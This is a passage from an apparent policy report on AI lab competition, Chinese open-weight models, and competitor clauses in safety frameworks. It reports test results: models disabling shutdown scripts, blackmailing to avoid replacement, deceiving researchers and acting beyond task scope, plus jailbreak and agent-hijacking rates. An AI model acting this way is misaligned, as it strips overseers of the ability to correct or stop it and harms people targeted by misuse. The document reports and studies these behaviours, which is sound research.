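- Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in February 2025 that the final race to human-level AI was under way and that Google couldn't keep building "nanny products", as The Verge reported. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. Google was also competing with OpenAI, so neither is good evidence about DeepSeek.
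- Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told investors on January 29 that R1 had strengthened his belief in open models and that the world's open standard should be American. The press also reported that Meta had set up "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods.
- Anthropic didn't cut its price when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Amodei published an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and later said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests for dangerous biological information.

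R1 therefore had a documented effect on OpenAI's release plans and openness, and probably on prices. No incumbent is known to have removed a safeguard because of it.

### What the safety tests found

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 within days of its release. They made 50 harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's refusals, and R1 complied with all of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 percent. But GPT-4o complied with 86 percent and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96 percent, so R1 was only slightly worse than some models from much older companies.

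CAISI found a wider gap that September, when it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material it read as an agent, an attack called agent hijacking. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

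NIST published these results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was not a disinterested judge. Its later evaluations are more favorable to Chinese models in places, which makes those evaluations easier to trust. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly known hijacking attack worked on the model, and that it resisted custom-made attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as closed American ones. It also refused most clearly malicious requests.

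GLM-5.2 was much less careful when nobody stated a malicious purpose. It never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their makers' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 without any of the filters a hosting company might add, so the comparison isn't quite equal. The test is realistic for people who download GLM-5.2, but it may exaggerate the danger for people who use its maker's own app.

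Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much such filters matter. Concordia, a Chinese safety organization, compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in November. When tested on whether it would let people switch it off, DeepSeek's model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Persistent jailbreak attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment but couldn't change the findings.

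Fangcun AI, a group with roots at Tsinghua University, got a similar result without taking money from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October Fangcun told DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it was about to be shut down, and that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognize when they were being tested, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

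Models from outside China also misbehave in this way. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a staged scenario where blackmail could save them from replacement. DeepSeek R1 used blackmail in 79 percent of runs, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent. The clearest weakness of Chinese models is in refusing people who want to misuse them.

CAISI hasn't tested safeguards every time. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The comparison also included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, but it doesn't show whether either model would help a criminal.

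### How long a closed lab's safeguards last

Weak safeguards matter more as open models become more capable. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. It judged GLM-5.2 about equal at hacking to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. If open models match the hacking ability of closed ones within months, a closed lab that restricts a dangerous model gives defenders only that long to prepare. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, urges defenders with access to the best closed models to use the time before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

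The best American models still lead open-weight models by a wide margin on cyberattack tests. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3, published in July, found a similar gap in a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

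These models also have many users, so their everyday failures matter more. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Fangcun says V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release.

### What China requires, and what its labs have added

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should check that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. The standard's list of risks includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but it prominently features political content. This helps explain why DeepSeek's early models avoided questions about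 the Tiananmen Square massacre but answered most malicious requests in CAISI's tests.

China's 2023 rules exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover publishing weights for foreigners to download. Some people at the companies have noticed this gap. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) describes work by DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers on China's rules, and warns that exemptions for open-source AI could pose risks without proper monitoring.

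Chinese AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments but disclosed little about what they do in practice. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed AI Safety Commitments that cover safety teams, testing and transparency. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which proposed "red lines" that no model should cross. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the details. Digitimes also quoted experts who said that Chinese firms are discreet because they fear damaging market confidence.

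By June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index had published its own safety framework, although Z.ai had promised one at the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that leaving everything to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the most serious risks.

This began to change in August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai also limited the hosted model's most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users at first. This resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but only for the two weeks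 before anyone could download the model.

DeepSeek went further on December 3, when it published a 12-page policy on what it calls systemic risk. Under the policy, the company compares each new model with the best available open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The result determines whether DeepSeek may release the new model's weights.

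| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

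TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release openly, with the filters it uses on its own servers turned off. This is a sensible response to the weakness Concordia measured. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's departments, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

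The tiers also have a serious flaw, because DeepSeek's standard depends on what its competitors have released. If Moonshot releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next one may drop from L2 to L1 and no longer go to the committee, even though it is no safer. Concordia found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. Under the new policy, it would apparently be an L1 model, despite what it did to the shutdown scripts.

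American labs' example probably isn't the main reason for DeepSeek's policy. Its four risk areas nearly match those in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term, which suggests that DeepSeek had European customers and regulators in mind. Its red lines draw on the framework that Concordia helped to write. Chinese law may have mattered too. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier.

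### Do open models check the power of closed labs?

Mistral responds to critics by pointing out that its customers can add their own safeguards. It also told Axios that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is a risk. It sees open models that outsiders can examine as the check on that power.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic decided which parts of METR's evidence about its research the public could see, and nobody outside the company could overrule it. A company that depends on a closed model can also lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. In Gan's model, complete and immediate openness slows the race, but Mistral and DeepSeek publish finished models rather than each research finding as they make it.

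But Mistral's answer works only for users who want controls, such as banks, and criminals won't add them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that whoever runs a downloaded model becomes responsible for monitoring it and controlling access. Both defenders and attackers can use the model to find flaws in the defenders' software. Inspection may reveal a dangerous ability after release, but by then nobody can remove it from the copies in circulation. Mistral also hasn't always followed its own argument, since it hasn't publicly released the weights of some models, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

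An open letter of July 24, 2026, shows how closely companies' views follow their business interests. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed when it came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). All the model developers that signed already published weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model, while the biggest closed labs increasingly use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Microsoft fits this pattern less clearly because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

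OpenAI took the other side in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models. He had a commercial interest in the warning, but CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give it some support.

### Chinese competition as an argument against American safety rules

American officials began using DeepSeek as an argument against safety rules within a week of R1's release. On January 27, 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Among other things, it had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump had promised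 during his campaign to revoke the order and did so on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made.

OpenAI made a similar argument in its own interest. In a submission to the White House on March 13, 2025, it said DeepSeek showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws. At a Senate hearing that May, Altman said that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style regulation.

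The argument didn't always persuade lawmakers. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order said that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win the race. It referred to competition with adversaries in general, so we can't attribute much of it to DeepSeek.

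Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from R1. A week before OpenAI's submission, it told the White House that R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, and argued that the government should test models for national security risks. Soon after R1's release, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea also blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, mainly because of worries about data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

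By 2026 the US government was paying more attention to restricting Chinese models than to deregulating American ones. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had copied American models' abilities by training on their outputs. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and its first group of recommendations focused on building an American alternative. If Congress acts on those recommendations, more American companies could enter the open-weight market, and their models' safeguards would be as easy to remove as those of Chinese models.

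## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Several labs have put in writing how a rival's conduct could change their own. A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a lab relax its safeguards or pledges if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organizations that had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged the danger of their models partly by comparison with competitors' models.

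These clauses are the most direct evidence of a response effect among AI labs, because they allow a lab to do less on safety if a rival is careless. They don't require a lab to do less, and no lab has announced that it has used one.

### What each clause allows

| Framework | Trigger | What the lab may relax | What it must disclose | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards in that risk area | The change, and evidence that OpenAI is still stricter than the rival | None announced |
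| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Protection of its model's weights | Nothing specific | None announced |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model already makes the same attack possible | The "critical" rating, which would stop development | Nothing specific | Outsiders couldn't tell |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A close competitor lacks strong safeguards | Its promises to delay highly capable models | A comparison with competitors and its reasons for going ahead | None as of February 2026 |

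OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area such as biological weapons or hacking when a rival has a model with High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) in that area. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

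When OpenAI's safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the dangerous models that other companies already offer. This less conspicuous passage may matter more than the clause, because rivals' carelessness could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, without the announcement that the clause requires. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may redact them.

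OpenAI made this kind of comparison with Chinese open-weight models before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It didn't need the clause, because it had judged that gpt-oss fell short of High capability. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, so the clause presumably still applied.

Google DeepMind's clause has become narrower. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of safety protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, but kept a clause about protecting a model's weights from theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download, and the clause lets DeepMind lower the recommended level of security if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different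 from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

Meta's 2025 framework includes the comparison with rivals in its definition of danger, not in a separate clause. A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If DeepSeek released a model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, a Meta model with the same ability would no longer meet the definition, since the attack could happen without it. Meta wouldn't have to relax a safeguard or tell anyone, and outsiders would see only a lower rating.

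Anthropic had a clause allowing it to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals before Google, Meta or OpenAI did. Its original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the clause to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google, Meta and OpenAI added similar clauses within six months, so the labs that copied Anthropic's framework may have copied the exception too.

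Before version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could make AI advance twice as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will wait until it can too. A single careless lab close to the frontier would release Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic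 would then have neither a clear lead nor only careful rivals. This is the most specific way a new lab could loosen an incumbent's standards.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards don't depend on rivals, including its filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If rivals' behavior is a major part of its case for going ahead at a high level of risk, Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". It kept the appendix on competitors when it issued version 3.4 in July.

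### Why the labs say they can't hold back alone

Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI argues that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk once a rival has released a dangerous model. Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer determines everyone's risk, supports this reasoning.

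Anthropic's staff also defend the change as more honest. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that the company let people believe it had committed to pause even if rivals didn't. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and included the exception based on rivals' actions in a footnote.

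A binding promise can also backfire. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave it a reason not to make that declaration. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, was much harsher, telling Axios that AI companies had stalled broad regulation for years and that it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place".

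### When relaxing adds to the risk

A lab has to make three judgments before it can say that relaxing its safety commitments does no harm, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can make any of them reliably. It must first establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as it looks, but rivals may exaggerate their results or use different tests, and labs struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection.

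The lab must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outside testing of a model won't reveal all of them. A lab under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that its rival is careless.

Whether relaxing safety commitments adds much risk depends on the type of harm. For misuse, the labs' argument holds only if criminals know about the model with weaker safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. A terrorist may have heard of ChatGPT but not of an obscure model with fewer safeguards. An attacker may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

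The argument is weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use a product. If a lab with 50 million users drops a safeguard against dangerous medical advice and a lab with a billion users follows, the number of people exposed rises 21-fold. The chance that some model escapes human control also grows with each lab that relaxes its safeguards, and Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might help each other.

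Other industries rarely excuse a company because its competitor is worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation uses comparisons to raise standards, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Courts may be unsympathetic to this excuse too. In some jurisdictions, a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines can hold each mine liable, even though the others would have caused the illness anyway.

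### Two labs that relax in response to each other

Suppose labs A and B each run a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each may relax its safeguards as long as its own risk stays at least 4 percent below its estimate of its rival's. If both could measure risk accurately, neither could relax. But suppose each overestimates its rival's risk by a quarter because it can't see all of the rival's safeguards.

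| Move | What the lab believes | A's true risk | B's true risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.0% |
| A relaxes | B is at 1.25% | 1.20% | 1.00% | 2.2% |
| B relaxes | A is at 1.50% | 1.20% | 1.44% | 2.6% |
| A relaxes again | B is at 1.80% | 1.73% | 1.44% | 3.1% |
| B relaxes again | A is at 2.16% | 1.73% | 2.07% | 3.8% |
| A relaxes a third time | B is at 2.59% | 2.49% | 2.07% | 4.5% |
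| B relaxes a third time | A is at 3.11% | 2.49% | 2.99% | 5.4% |

No single move adds as much as one percentage point, and whichever lab moves believes it is still the safer of the two. Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the last column, the two risks are assumed to be independent. If only the weaker model matters, as the labs assume in their defense, the risk still triples, from 1 to 3 percent.

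A careless entrant can have a large effect even if everyone measures risk accurately. Suppose A and B each still have a risk of 1 percent when lab C arrives with a risk of 3 percent. C's arrival raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 2.0 to 4.9 percent, which is the composition effect. If A and B then let their own risks rise to 2.88 percent each, as the rule allows, the chance rises to 8.5 percent. In this example, the response effect is larger than the composition effect.

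### Four labs weaken their pledges to pause

In July 2026 the expert panel that grades labs for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if they approached a danger line. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the reviewers' objections:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause alone with one that depends on competitors.
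- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements according to competitors' behavior.
- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also backslid on its pause commitments.

OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its safety advisory group. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) base the title's conclusion on an analysis of which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows.

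One reviewer on the index panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't support this if the reviewer meant the 2026 rewrite, since OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier and Google had added its first a year earlier. Anthropic's broader clause of October 2024 is a more plausible influence because it came before both.

A lab can weaken its promises without changing its practice. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had. But it dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models from theft by hostile governments, and now treats that protection as a goal for the whole industry. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and in November it used that freedom to delay training. Because such a pause is optional, rivals and regulators can't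 rely on it.

By the summer of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they could support a slowdown or pause, but none had promised to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would support one only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify.

### Has OpenAI cut its safety testing?

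It is harder to establish whether labs have become less careful in practice. The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testers' time from months to days. GPT-4's testers had six months before its launch in 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

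OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The new Preparedness Framework, which The Decoder noted came out shortly after these reports, is consistent with that reply. Every model it covers must undergo automated tests, but slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, happens only if the safety advisory group wants more evidence. Automation can make a few days of testing far more productive than in 2023, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. METR also said that it did its pre-release testing of o3 in a relatively short time.

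Later evidence is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI led the index in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of risk and worked with a wider range of outside testers. But it disclosed that those testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage before its release. Labs don't routinely publish how long testers get with each model, so people outside the labs can't tell whether the cut in testing time reported in 2025 lasted.

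Outsiders may soon learn more, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company. Amodei's promise of similar access and the White House accord came earlier, so OpenAI may have been copying a rival, keeping a promise to the government, or both.

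### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI also accepted considerable delays and extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for hacking, the first time it had rated any model that high, and set stricter safeguards for its release.

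At the end of that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

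OpenAI gave up a planned October release of a model that it expected to be much better at working without human help. This was a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by December 1, when Gray Swan published its cheating tests. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back an agent that lies or opens apps without permission. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with an obedient model that could help a terrorist.

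Astra's hacking ability is a better test, because most of the victims would be outsiders. By August, Z.ai and Moonshot had released open-weight models that were strong at hacking and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that these releases triggered its clause, but it tightened its safeguards instead, citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence of what Astra could do. An accident and a more dangerous model therefore influenced OpenAI more than its rivals' carelessness did, at least during months of intense public scrutiny.

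### New labs or old rivals?

None of the four clauses names a company. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer", Anthropic to "competitors" and Google DeepMind to "all relevant organisations". The more specific wording points to makers of open-weight models. Google compares its models with "publicly available" ones, and Microsoft, in its own framework, with "currently available open-weights models". Makers of open-weight models include DeepSeek and Mistral, but also Meta and Alibaba, which had AI labs long before 2023.

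The dates are only weak evidence that new labs prompted these clauses. OpenAI added its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1 and two months after xAI released Grok 3. But Google published its first clause two weeks after R1, which is little time to draft a policy, and Anthropic's broader clause came before both models.

People who commented on the clauses mostly blamed competition in general. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes OpenAI's change to growing pressure on commercial developers to release models quickly. Kaplan didn't say which competitors were blazing ahead. The Financial Times named rivals when it reported that OpenAI had shortened its tests, but xAI was the only new lab among them.

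Rivalry among the older firms could probably have produced these clauses even without the labs founded since 2021. OpenAI, Google and Meta would still be competing. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, a year and a half before it published a safety framework, so OpenAI would still have had a careless rival to worry about. New labs add to the pressure. Anthropic competes hard for the same customers, which gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry however careful Anthropic is. A less careful lab such as xAI makes it more likely that someone will trigger one of these clauses.

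By February 2026, xAI and DeepSeek were both more than two years old, and by Anthropic's account neither had created the situation Anthropic feared. The risk from a new lab will grow once Anthropic has a highly capable model, because one close competitor without strong safeguards would then be enough to release Anthropic from its promises to delay.

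## The labs founded since 2024 and the rules that reach them

A lab that has never sold anything could one day be the competitor that releases Anthropic from its promises. Since 2024, well-known researchers have left OpenAI, Google and Meta to found their own companies, and investors have given several of these companies more than a billion dollars before they had a product. The table lists some of the largest, along with Noeri, a smaller lab that works on self-improving AI.

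| Lab | Founded | Founders | Money raised | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | About $4.6 billion | Open-weight models |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | About $8 billion | A safe superintelligence as its only product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati | More than $2 billion | Models that customers can adapt |
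| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | David Silver | $1.1 billion | AI that learns from experience instead of human data |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion | An alternative to language models |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Early 2026 | Richard Socher, Yuandong Tian and others | $650 million | AI that improves itself |
| Noeri | 2026 | Yejin Choi, Carlos Guestrin | $110 million | Self-improving AI for companies and science |
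| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Seed funding from Alphabet and others | Automated scientific and engineering experiments |

Most of these dates and sums come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026), a survey of the new labs by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The survey counts $5 billion from Nvidia in SSI's total, but Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the amount.

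SSI's main selling point is safety. Reflection and Thinking Machines offer openness and customization. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines isn't currently trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Recursive, Discovery Loop and Noeri want to automate research, and so does Mirendil, a startup from former Anthropic researchers. Ineffable and AMI are mainly betting on a different technical approach.

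None of these labs had a publicly known frontier model in autumn 2026. Thinking Machines' best models scored 25 and 26 in October on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many capability tests, while the top five models scored 54 to 58, according to FutureSearch (2026). Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30. In the basic version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a newcomer this far behind has no effect on the leader's precautions.

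FutureSearch expects SSI to be the first of the new labs to reach the frontier, around April 2031, but its range runs from November 2027 to July 2039. It also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any of them has "anything serious".

### Safe Superintelligence, which has published nothing

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 (Hetzner 2024, in Fortune). Seven months later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Like Anthropic's founders, he left OpenAI to build the same technology more safely, but his company hopes to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing along the way. It wants to make its AI more capable as quickly as it can, provided that its safety work stays ahead.

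This plan removes one of the main reasons to cut corners, because a lab with no product doesn't have to shorten its testing when a rival launches a better chatbot. But SSI also has no customers to complain about its mistakes or switch to a competitor, and companies like Gray Swan have no SSI model to test.

Investors can still apply pressure. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some were pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The same article relayed an investor's claim that SSI would launch a model within days, which didn't happen, so its account of the investors may be unreliable too. SSI is more clearly speeding up. In July it announced that Nvidia's money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

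Sutskever has also softened his position on releases. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) describes an interview in which he said that even a lab aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. If so, SSI may serve customers after all, starting when its models are most capable and it has the least experience with public use.

SSI's secrecy also prevents it from setting an example. Anthropic's race to the top depends on rivals being able to read about a safety technique and copy it, and SSI hasn't published one. Rivals also can't see how close SSI is to building a dangerous system. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a well-funded lab that reveals nothing could make restraint harder even if its staff are very careful.

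SSI's effect on other labs' safety teams is probably small. FutureSearch could verify only two former senior employees of the big three labs among SSI's staff of about 50. A takeover might matter more, because a buyer would get SSI's research but might not keep the company's promise to put safety first. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and after SSI refused, Gross left for Meta's superintelligence lab.

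### How Thinking Machines tested its first model

Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has taken nearly the opposite approach. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, and described its safety tests in the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and a longer essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

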